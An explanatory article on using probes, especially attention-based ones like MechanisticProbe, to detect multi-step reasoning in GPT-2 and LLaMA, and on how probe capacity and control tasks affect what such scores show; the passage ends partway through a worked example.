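# Attention-based probes as evidence of multi-step reasoning in transformers, and how far the probe itself can create the structure

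## What does a probe measure, and what would count as finding a reasoning step?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on the internal values of a larger neural network to predict a property the researcher has labelled. The larger network's parameters do not change while the probe trains. If the probe predicts the property well on examples that were not in its training data, the property is *decodable* from those internal values. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, whichyielded a comparison of probes to thermometers placed at many points inside a network. They used networks that classified images. Language researchers were by then training similar classifiers on word vectors, and they later looked for parts of speech, tense and sentence structure inside language models.

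Reasoning is a newer target for probes. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning explicit when the model writes out its steps and implicit when the steps stay inside the model. Because internal steps can't be read directly, evidence for them has to be indirect. The survey mentions probes of hidden states, pictures of attention and tests of the model's predictions as ways to get it.

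### From a list of numbers to attention weights

Suppose a model receives the list 7, 3, 9, 1 and has to produce the second smallest number, which is 3. This is a smaller version of the kind of task that Hou, Li and colleagues studied in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), where they gave lists of 16 numbers to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

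GPT-2 is a transformer, as are most language models today. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in this task, whole numbers. Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates all of them. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

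$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any comparison of 3 with 1 depends on it. Each layer adds to the vector and does not simply overwrite it, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, so a trace of the original number can survive many layers up.

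An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head the token under update supplies a query vector $q$. That token and all earlier ones supply a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A[i,j] = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. For any one token the weights sum to one. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to token $i$'s hidden state.

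The last token has a special role because the model uses its final hidden state to predict the next token, which here is the answer. Suppose that in one head, the last token's attention weights on 7, 3, 9 and 1 are 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45. The model could be singling out the two smallest numbers, but the weights alone don't establish this. Attention weights indicate where information may be flowing, as Sawant and Krejčí point out, but they don't show what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

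### Training the probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes the original model, its training data, the probe, and a second, labelled dataset for the probe. The probe's score depends on all four, even when a paper reports it as a fact about the model alone.

For the number task, the researcher would generate several thousand lists, feed each to the frozen model and record some internal values, such as the last token's hidden state at the sixth layer. The researcher labels each record, for instance with the correct answer, then sets aside some of the records, say a fifth, and fits the probe to the rest by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as they can. The probe's score is its accuracy on the records set aside. The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a learned matrix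 $W$, adds a learned vector $b$ and turns the result into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. A more complex probe has hidden layers of its own.

An attention-based probe takes the model's attention weights as input, which Belinkov's definition permits because it allows any intermediate output of the model as a probe's input. The term "attention probe" can also mean a probe with its own attention layer, as in EleutherAI's *attention probes* and *ReLope* (2026). This layer learns how much weight to give each token's frozen hidden state. These weights are part of the probe, not the model, and learning them adds to the probe's capacity. In *ReLope*, the layer adds one parameter for each dimension of the hidden state.

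### A tree as the label

Part-of-speech labels attach to words. To probe for reasoning, a researcher needs labels for a process, and Hou and colleagues get them by assuming that the solution of a problem forms a reasoning tree. Its nodes are the statements that the solution needs, with the answer at the root. For the k-th smallest number, the leaves are the k smallest numbers and the root is the k-th. The list 7, 3, 9, 1 with k = 2 gives this:

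```
        3            root (height 1): the answer
       / \
      1   3          leaves (height 0): the two smallest numbers

      7, 9           not in the tree
```

One label records whether a number is in the tree, and the other records the height of a node in the tree, which is the step at which it enters. If a probe recovered both from the model's internals, the result would be consistent with the model first picking out 1 and 3 and then selecting 3 from the pair. In that case, the pair would be an intermediate result that the model computes and that its answer depends on, which can fairly be called a reasoning step.

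The tree is still the researcher's hypothesis about how the model finds the second smallest number. The model could instead delete the minimum, 1, and take the minimum of what remains. It could also count how many numbers are smaller than each one and pick the number with a count of one. Counting ranks all four numbers, including 7 and 9, so a probe could recover the tree's labels from those ranks without error even if the model never grouped 1 with 3.

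### A hidden state that only stores the list

Now suppose the model has done no work on the list at all, and its last hidden state contains just the four numbers in order, $h = (7, 3, 9, 1)$. A researcher trains a probe on thousands of such states, with the second smallest number as the label. The probe can succeed by working out the answer itself:

1. Compare the first two numbers. The lower is 3 and the higher is 7.
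2. Compare the last two. The lower is 1 and the higher is 9.
3. Take the larger of the two lower numbers, max(3, 1) = 3, and the smaller of the two higher ones, min(7, 9) = 7.
4. Take the smaller of those results, min(3, 7) = 3.

This recipe gives the second smallest of any four numbers. A small neural network can compute it, since $\max(a,b) = b + \max(0, a-b)$ and $\min(a,b) = a - \max(0, a-b)$, and $\max(0, x)$ is a standard building block of such networks. Three hidden layers are enough. Comparing each number with the answer then shows which ones belong to the tree. Here 3 and 1 do, because they do not exceed the answer, while 7 and 9 are too large.

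Scoring on held-out lists detects a probe that has memorised its training lists, but it doesn't help here because this probe has learned the rule and gets new lists right too.

The capacity confound is that a high-capacity probe may score well because of a computation that takes place in the probe itself. A probe's capacity is the range of input-to-label functions it can learn, given its form, size, regularisation and training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing of its input. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives this as one reason for concern about large probes, and Hou and colleagues wanted theirs to be simple so that it would not "learn the task itself".

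A linear probe fails to output the answer from the same four stored numbers. Raising the 9 to 12 leaves the answer at 3, so the probe's weight on the third number would have to be zero. Since the largest number can be in any position, all four weights would have to be zero, and the probe would return the same value for every list. So the same hidden state yields a perfect score with one probe and a poor score with another. The failure also depends on the storage format, since a linear probe might do better if the state held the same numbers in another form.

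This matters in practice because, under mild conditions, real hidden states almost surely retain the information in their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for GPT-type transformers, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. If the activation functions are smooth enough and the starting parameters come from a continuous random distribution, two different inputs produce different last-token hidden states with probability one. The squared distance between the two states is an analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct parameters that separate the two inputs. A random draw of parameters therefore almost surely misses the exceptional set, and gradient descent does not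 lead into it. In billions of comparisons on six trained language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two inputs with the same state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the theorem.

The theorem does not guarantee that an ordinary probe trained on a few thousand examples can recover the right label. Two states can differ by very little, and the function that maps a state to its label may be far too intricate for such a probe to learn. But the theorem does rule out the inference from "the answer can be recovered from this layer" to "the model must have computed it by this layer". Alain and Bengio had made a related point with a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as the raw bytes of a file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could not recognize the lion by reading them. Similarly, a layer of a network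 cannot add information about the input to what the previous layer held, but it can change how easily a given reader can extract that information. A probe score therefore measures how easily one family of probes can extract the information, and a reasoning step should show up as something that the model has made easier to extract than it was in the bare input.

The confound is also not evidence that a model isn't reasoning. A strong enough probe can score the same on a state in which the model has already worked out the 3 as on a state that only stores the list.

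### Four claims behind one score

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reviews the usual objections to probe scores: they may reflect the probe rather than the representation, they need a suitable baseline, and they do not establish that the model uses the information. Together with decodability, these objections suggest four separate claims that a researcher might base on one high score.

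The most modest claim is that the tree can be decoded from the model's internal values. Even for this claim, a probe's score needs a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. In the 16-number lists of Hou and colleagues, with k = 2, fourteen numbers lie outside the tree, so always answering "outside" is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A low score is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues observe that the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

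The next claim is that the score comes from the model's internals. The capacity confound could also explain the score, and so could the input text. If the answer usually came second in the generated lists, a probe could predict it from position, without using anything the model had computed. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes. To tell the two apart, researchers run the same probe on the raw input, try weaker probes, or use control tasks, whose random labels a probe can predict only by memorising them.

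A researcher may also claim that training produced the structure, but even untrained networks contain features that probes can use. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an image network before any training, and its random layers cut the probes' test error on handwritten digits from 8 to 2 per cent. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports a similar test on a language model with 35 million parameters, using probes that classified whole stories. With all the model's parameters reset to random values, the probes still reached about 40 per cent of their relative accuracy. Only the improvement over a random model can count as an effect of training. Even that improvement may have little to do with reasoning. For example, probes will do better on a model that has learned to store the size of each number in an easily readable form than on a random network, even if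 the model never compares two numbers.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the structure to reach its answer. Training a probe doesn't test this claim, because the probe learns from recorded values after the model has finished with them. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a linguistic property was constant throughout the models' training data, and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe on attention patterns may also miss what is causally important, because the attention itself may not be causal.

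To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, a researcher has to intervene by changing the model's internal values and checking its output. Suppose GPT-2 holds 1 and 3 as a selected pair and takes the larger. Replacing its representation of that pair with the representation of 2 and 5 from another list should change its answer from 3 to 5. If a probe can read the pair but the model doesn't use it, the answer would stay 3.

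## How can a reasoning tree be read from attention weights?

Researchers read grammar from attention weights before they tried to read reasoning from them. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a language model in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides. They treated each of its 144 attention heads as a ready-made classifier that links a word to whichever other word gets the most attention. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, against 40.0 per cent for a rule that always points two words to the left. But no single head could parse whole sentences. The best one linked 34.5 per cent of words to the word that governs them, against 26.3 per cent for a rule that always chooses the next word.

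Clark and colleagues then combined the heads with an attention-based probe. The probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{h} w_h\,\alpha^h_{ij} + u_h\,\alpha^h_{ji}\Big),$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. Training fits only the $w_h$ and $u_h$, which makes 288 numbers in all. This probe got 61 per cent of the links right. A larger version, which chose the weights according to the two words involved, got 77 per cent. On a BERT with mostly random weights the larger version managed only 30 per cent, but a small network that had the words and their distance, and no attention at all, reached 58 per cent. So a good part of the 77 was available without BERT's attention.

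Other attempts to get whole trees out of attention went less well. The earliest used translation models (*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2019). In one of those studies, the best tree from a single head had 38.87 per cent of its links right, according to the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020). *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) found heads in BERT that follow particular relations, but the full trees it extracted were not much better than a tree that links each word to its neighbour. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) gives one reason why this is hard, which is that attention can connect two words because they refer to the same thing or have similar meanings, even when they have no grammatical link.

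### Which weights the probe keeps

Hou and colleagues' method, MechanisticProbe, applies the same kind of probe to reasoning trees instead of parse trees. The model receives statements and a question, and the probe has to recover the tree that leads from the statements to the answer. In the number task, each number counts as a statement, and the question doesn't need to be written out because it never changes.

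A model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $T$ input tokens has $L \times H \times T^2$ attention weights. LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads, has about ten million for an input of 100 tokens. MechanisticProbe discards most of them before probe training starts.

The first step keeps only the weights that the last token gives to the others, because the model produces its answer there. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so for a list of 16 numbers this reduces 36,864 weights to 2,304. The second step averages over the heads in each layer, which leaves 192 values. For each number, the probe receives only twelve values, one per layer, without the number itself or its position in the list.

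Hou and colleagues also checked whether the other tokens attended differently from the last token. For k = 2, they fixed the positions of the two target numbers and plotted the attention of every token. Most tokens, much like the last one, attended to both target numbers in the low layers and to the second smallest number in the high layers.

LLaMA needs further steps because its statements are sentences of several tokens each. MechanisticProbe treats each sentence as one unit and, for LLaMA, pools the attention to it from all of the question's tokens, not just the last. The paper's text describes averaging over the statement's tokens and taking the maximum over the question's tokens, but its printed formula takes the maximum over both.

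Suppose that in one head the first question token gives the two tokens of a statement weights of 0.10 and 0.02, and the second gives them 0.04 and 0.08. The formula yields 0.10. Averaging within the statement first gives 0.06 for each question token, so the maximum is 0.06. For LLaMA with solved examples in its prompt, the code that Hou and colleagues released, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), follows the text but takes the maximum over the question tokens first. That leaves 0.10 and 0.08, which average 0.09. The description here follows the text and the code in averaging over the statement and taking the maximum over the question. Hou and colleagues preferred the average for statements because a maximum can't distinguish statements that share many words.

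They also removed layers that LLaMA did not need by switching off attention one layer at a time, starting at the top, and leaving it off if the total loss of accuracy stayed under 5 per cent. With four solved examples in the prompt (the 4-shot setting), LLaMA could do without attention in 13 of its 32 layers on one task and 15 on the other. A fine-tuned LLaMA could do without it in 18. The actual loss was around 2 per cent. Each statement is therefore represented by a row of 19, 17 or 14 values, one for each remaining layer.

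### Two questions about each statement

Predicting a whole tree at once would take a complex probe, so Hou and colleagues split the prediction into two:

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A)\cdot P(G \mid V, A).$$

Here $A$ stands for the reduced attention weights, $G$ for the tree and $V$ for the set of statements in it. The first factor covers whether each statement is useful, meaning that it belongs to the tree. The second covers the height of each useful statement. The heights determine the tree, because trees in these tasks may have several leaves but have at most one node at each height above them. The probe is given the correct set of useful statements when it predicts heights, so mistakes about usefulness do not lower the height score.

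Hou and colleagues answer both questions with a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, whose k is unrelated to the k of the number task. It classifies a row of attention values by a vote among the eight most similar labelled rows, with closer rows counting for more. The classifier only stores labelled examples and has no parameters to adjust. They chose it to limit what the probe could learn about the task.

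Take the list 7, 3, 9, 1 with k = 2 again, and suppose for simplicity that the model has only two layers, with the following invented weights:

| Number | Weight in the low layer | Weight in the high layer | In the tree? | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | – |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 | yes | 1 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | – |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | yes | 0 |

If the model treats other lists the same way, the row for 3 will lie close to the rows of other second-smallest numbers, regardless of their size or position in the list. The low layer separates 1 and 3 from the rest, and the high layer separates 3 from 1, which is enough for the classifier to get both labels right.

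For GPT-2, the released code draws 1,024 test lists and splits the pooled rows of numbers after the 512th row. It stores one part and tests on the other, then swaps them and averages the two results. For LLaMA, it uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set while the other four supply the labelled examples.

### How the scores work

MechanisticProbe measures the classifier with an F1 score. For the class "in the tree", F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "in the tree" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of tree members that it finds). The usefulness score is the plain average of the F1 for "in the tree" and the F1 for "outside", however rare either class is, so a probe that always guesses the more common class scores poorly. For k = 2, always answering "outside" is 87.5 per cent accurate, but its F1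 is 93.3 for "outside" and 0 for "in the tree", an average of only 46.7 out of 100.

Hou and colleagues then rescale this figure against the same probe trained on a network with random weights:

$$S_{P1} = \frac{F_1(V \mid A) - F_1(V \mid A_{\mathrm{rand}})}{1 - F_1(V \mid A_{\mathrm{rand}})}.$$

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better on the trained model than on the random one, and 1 means that it makes no mistakes. For fine-tuned GPT-2 at k = 2, the F1 is 96.77, against 48.60 for the random network. Expressed in percentages,

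$$S_{P1} = \frac{96.77 - 48.60}{100 - 48.60} = \frac{48.17}{51.40} \approx 93.7.$$

The random network scores barely higher than the lazy guess. The height score $S_{P2}$ has the same form, with $F_1(G \mid V, A)$ in place of $F_1(V \mid A)$. Hou and colleagues call the comparison with the random network a control task, but they describe a random-model baseline, in which the labels stay the same and only the network changes.

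The raw height figures need some care. The random network gets 73.18 for heights at k = 2, which looks high for a network that has learned nothing. The released code explains it. Each useful number carries two yes-or-no labels, one for being among the k smallest and one for being the answer. The first is always "yes" for a useful number, so its F1 is 100 for any network, and it pulls the average up. Rescaling removes the effect. If $f$ and $r$ are the F1 scores for the answer label alone on the trained and the random network, then

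$$S_{P2} = \frac{\frac{1+f}{2} - \frac{1+r}{2}}{1 - \frac{1+r}{2}} = \frac{f - r}{1 - r},$$

so the free half drops out. At k = 2 the random network's 73.18 corresponds to an F1 of only about 46 for finding the answer.

The LLaMA baseline differs from the 4-shot model in more than its weights. In the released code, the random LLaMA gets no solved examples and keeps all 32 layers. The code also averages over the question's tokens for the random LLaMA, instead of taking the maximum as it does for the 4-shot model.

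### Results on the number task

GPT-2 as OpenAI released it has an accuracy of 0 at finding the k-th smallest number in a list. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8, each on 980,000 random lists of 16 numbers. They used only numbers that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned copies and both scores, as percentages.

| k | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, fine-tuned | Usefulness, pretrained | Height, pretrained |
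|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.63 | 92.94 | – | 7.09 | – |
| 2 | 99.42 | 93.71 | 98.05 | 5.88 | 20.65 |
| 3 | 98.23 | 91.62 | 95.76 | 13.48 | 13.59 |
| 4 | 94.89 | 88.34 | 92.52 | 20.73 | 8.04 |
| 5 | 93.38 | 87.54 | 88.17 | 24.15 | 13.81 |
| 6 | 92.62 | 86.89 | 95.06 | 24.82 | 11.18 |
| 7 | 91.37 | 76.61 | 91.56 | 25.87 | below 1 |
| 8 | 91.29 | 78.73 | 93.93 | 22.30 | 1.06 |

There is no height score for k = 1 because the tree then has only one node. The two versions of GPT-2 score very differently at every k, and since both are trained networks, the difference comes from learning this task, not from training on text in general. The pretrained model never gives the right answer, but its scores aren't zero. At k = 7, the probe recovers about a quarter of the possible improvement over a random network. Hou and colleagues noticed that one of pretrained GPT-2's top layers gives slightly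 more attention to the largest number, so the model already has some sensitivity to size, which a probe for the smallest numbers can use.

The attention pattern does not depend much on which parameters are fine-tuned. For k = 2, training only the attention parameters gave 99.31 per cent accuracy, and training only the MLP parameters gave 94.11 per cent. Both models had attention patterns and probe scores close to those of the fully fine-tuned model. Training only the bias parameters, the constants that a layer adds to its results, gave 76.84 per cent accuracy and a somewhat different pattern.

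### Results on proofs and science questions

ProofWriter is a dataset of small logic puzzles in English. A typical one contains the fact "Erin is cold" and the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough", among other statements, and asks whether Erin is rough. The dataset includes a proof for each puzzle, and Hou and colleagues took their trees from these proofs. The tree for this puzzle has depth 1, with the fact at height 0 and the rule at height 1, so the two heights correspond to two kinds of sentence, facts and rules. In a puzzle of depth 0, a single statement is enough to answer the question.

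They tested LLaMA 7B in the 4-shot setting, which gave better accuracy than prompts with no examples, two or eight, and also in a version with fine-tuned attention parameters that answered every question correctly. For each number of statements they sampled 1,024 puzzles. These are the results at depth 1:

| Statements | Usefulness, 4-shot | Height, 4-shot | Accuracy, 4-shot | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, fine-tuned |
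|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 95.12 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 92.19 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 90.53 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 89.55 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 88.38 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 86.13 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

The usefulness score of 4-shot LLaMA falls from 44.83 with 4 statements to 9.39 with 24. With 24 statements, the probe's raw F1 is 53.25 for LLaMA and 48.40 for the random network, so the probe can barely pick out the useful statements, although LLaMA still answers 86 per cent of these puzzles correctly. Heights remain easy to recover once the probe is given the useful statements, so a puzzle can have a high height score even though the probe would have failed to find the nodes of its tree.

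Fine-tuning raises every score except the usefulness score at depth 0, which falls from 57.21 in the 4-shot setting to 49.08. Hou and colleagues nevertheless write that the fine-tuned scores are always higher, and they infer that fine-tuning makes LLaMA follow the tree more clearly.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, consists of multiple-choice questions from middle-school science exams. Hou and colleagues used a version in which other researchers had annotated around 1,000 questions with reasoning trees. That was too few for fine-tuning, so they tested only 4-shot LLaMA. At depth 1 the usefulness score was 97.49 and the height score 61.73; at depth 2 they were 96.49 and 53.40. The pattern was almost the reverse on ProofWriter, where usefulness was hard to read and height was easy. The probe separates useful from useless statements in ARC almost perfectly, even though LLaMA answered only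 about 56 per cent of the questions correctly.

### When each part of the tree appears

If a model reasons in steps, traces of those steps should appear in some order. Hou and colleagues looked for this order by giving the probe the first layer's attention weights, then those of the first two layers, and so on up to the top layer. A sharp rise in the probe's score when a layer is added means that this layer's weights make the label easier to predict. A plateau means that the later layers add little that the probe can use. Those layers may still attend to the useful statements, since their weights could repeat information the probe already has from the lower layers.

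In fine-tuned GPT-2, the usefulness score is high after the first few layers and then rises slowly, while the height score stays low until layer 10 of 12. A plot of average attention by rank fits this. With k = 2, the last token attends to the two smallest numbers in the low layers, and its attention shifts to the second smallest in the top layers. This order matches the tree, from the leaves to the root.

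The curves for 4-shot LLaMA have a similar shape on ProofWriter. For puzzles with 4 to 20 statements, the usefulness score levels off at layer 2 and the height score rises until the middle layers. Hou and colleagues also tested the probe on each height separately. It identifies statements at height 0 by layer 2, but those at height 1 only gradually, in the middle layers. On ARC, usefulness also levels off at layer 2 and height in the middle layers.

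MechanisticProbe's most specific evidence for step-by-step reasoning is the timing across layers, because a single score over all layers would be the same if the model did everything at once. But for long ProofWriter puzzles, the usefulness curve levels off at a low score, so "early" describes only the little that the probe can read.

### Longer lists

Hou and colleagues then made the number task harder by giving GPT-2 lists of 64 numbers, with k from 1 to 32, again fine-tuning a separate model for each k. Accuracy fell smoothly as k grew, from nearly 100 per cent to around 15. The height score dropped quickly and reached 0 at a k of about 20, while the usefulness score fell more slowly and stayed above 30 throughout, even where the model was mostly wrong.

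They conclude that GPT-2 solves the task in two consecutive steps, and that the second fails first when the task is too hard for the model. If they are right, a fine-tuned GPT-2 asked to find the 25th smallest of 64 numbers can still roughly tell which ones are small but can no longer pick out the 25th.

The result fits that account, and it would be hard to explain if both scores only measured the model's overall ability at the task. Two things weaken this evidence slightly. First, the answer becomes a rarer label as k grows. It is one of two useful numbers at k = 2 but one of 20 at k = 20, and a classifier that takes a vote among eight neighbours will seldom predict a label that rare unless the attention weights clearly distinguish it. Second, GPT-2 still gives some right answers where the height score is 0, so the averaged attention weights must miss some of what produces those answers.

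In related tests without the probe, larger versions of GPT-2 did better at high values of k. Smaller versions could also handle high k when Hou and colleagues made the task easier by drawing the 64 numbers from a smaller set.

### What Hou and colleagues concluded, and later models

Hou and colleagues conclude that, in many cases, the models carry out multi-step reasoning inside their layers. They write that the results on the number task "further confirm" that fine-tuned GPT-2 follows the tree, but in the closing section they say only that the findings support the claim that language models *may* reason in this way. They back the probe scores with a test that removed attention heads from GPT-2 and with a correlation between LLaMA's height scores and its accuracy.

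Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks are limited to trees of depth 0, 1 or 2. On ProofWriter they left out everything deeper than 1, about 30 per cent of the data, because the right tree is then ambiguous. Suppose a third statement in the puzzle about Erin is "If someone is rough then they are white", and the question is whether Erin is white. The annotated proof starts from the fact that Erin is cold, derives that she is rough and then that she is white. A model could instead merge the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white" and use the fact about Erin last. Both routes give the right answer, but they put the same statements at different heights in the tree, and nobody knows in advance which route the model takes.

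Averaging over heads is another limit, since different heads can do different jobs and averaging obscures the differences. Hou and colleagues think this matters most for models with few layers and many heads, which might carry out several steps in parallel within a layer. The method also needs a one-token answer, such as "true" or a single number. It doesn't apply as it stands to problems that a model solves by writing out a chain of thought, as many current models do for their hardest problems.

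Researchers still cite the study, for example in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), but no published work seems to apply MechanisticProbe to a model newer than LLaMA 7B. The nearest later analysis is probably *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), which examines three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It measures how much the tokens of the final answer attend to the written reasoning, and finds heads whose attention moves along the reasoning text as the answer proceeds. It also finds heads in the lowest layer whose attention to the reasoning looks strong only because the reasoning is long. These heads spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions. The paper's measurements involve no reasoning tree and concern steps already written down, so they neither confirm nor contradict what Hou and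 colleagues found about steps that stay inside the model.

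## How can a control task show whether the probe has learned the task itself?

Hou and colleagues called their comparison with a random network a "control task", but Hewitt and Liang, who introduced the term in 2019, meant a different test. They keep the trained model unchanged and give each word in the vocabulary one random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar and meaning don't affect these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its hidden state and applying the label it has memorised for that word. Its accuracy then indicates how well it can perform by memorising alone.

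### Random tags and random links

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks for two common probing tasks. In one of them, part-of-speech tagging, the probe uses a word's hidden state to predict which of 45 tags it has, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they randomly assign each distinct word, or word type, one of the same 45 tags, drawn in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but if its random tag is "adverb", the correct control-task answer is "adverb" in both phrases.

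In the other task, the probe has to find the word that governs each word of a sentence. A fixed random position can't serve as the label here, because a six-word sentence has no position 12. Instead, each word type gets one of three rules with equal probability: it points to itself, the first word or the last word. These links need not form a tree, but Hewitt and Liang score each link separately in the real task too.

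They define a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have learned the task itself. If it can memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, it could also have learned the real tags largely word by word.

### What the test found in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model older than BERT that reads sentences word by word with recurrent networks instead of using attention. They trained the probes on hidden states from ELMo's first layer for about 40,000 parsed English sentences. Their default neural-network probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The bilinear probe, which replaces the linear probe in the second task, scores each pair of words with a single learned matrix. The last two columns give results for probes whose limits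 Hewitt and Liang chose using the control tasks.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, limited probe | Selectivity, limited probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Tags, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 15.4 |
| Links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
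| Links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| Links, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

For part-of-speech tagging, the network with one hidden layer beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. Its advantage on the real task could therefore easily come from its greater capacity and not from anything in ELMo. The linear probe also has enough capacity to get 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

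With default settings, the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.6 (89.0 minus 82.4). The paper's running text gives 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training. The bilinear probe is still more selective than the networks, but by much less than a selectivity of 16.7 would imply.

Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the one-layer tagging network from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. The right amount of weight decay, which penalises large parameters, also helped, especially for links. Training on fewer sentences worked for tags but reduced accuracy too much for links. It worked for tags presumably because a general rule can carry over from a few examples, while each word's random tag has to be learned from examples of that word.

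Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, did not reliably help. A dropout rate of 0.4 lowered the selectivity of the two-layer tagging network from 4.2 to 3.4, although it helped the bilinear probe a great deal. Stopping training early made little difference for tags but helped the networks on links.

In most settings, networks still found links more accurately than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about sentence structure may be stored in a form that a bilinear probe can't read. So they don't always recommend the most selective probe.

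### Why the layers changed places

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same difference in accuracy, but selectivity reversed the order. They also tested an untrained network that read ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results of the linear probe on tags, with the control accuracies worked out from the other two columns:

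| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer leads on accuracy because it is closer to the words, so a probe can more easily recognise a word and use its usual tag. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, yet the probe loses only 0.6 points on the real task, so the probe may depend more on information that ELMo draws from the context. The second layer's accuracy is barely higher than an untrained network's, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the layer has learned next to nothing about parts of speech.

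This reading is plausible, but the results don't establish it. Selectivity also rises when a layer retains less information about which word it is representing, and that is weak evidence of how well it represents grammar. The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang claim. They write that the second layer is more selective for all probes and both tasks, but in their own results the bilinear probe on links has a selectivity of 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second.

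### Why the random labels have to recur

A control task works only if types from the training data recur in the test data. Hewitt and Liang put the best possible score at the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Many later papers use a similar-looking label-shuffled control, which permutes the real labels among the examples but doesn't tie them to anything that recurs in the test data.

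Suppose a task uses four numbers, 1, 3, 7 and 9, and two labels, A and B. Two probes each read the hidden state of one number in a list. The first has no capacity and always outputs A. The second memorises every training example and outputs the label that appeared most often with that number.

A control task might give the four numbers the fixed labels A, B, B and A. If the test set contains each number once, in new lists, the memorising probe gets all four right and the constant probe gets two, so their scores reveal the difference in capacity.

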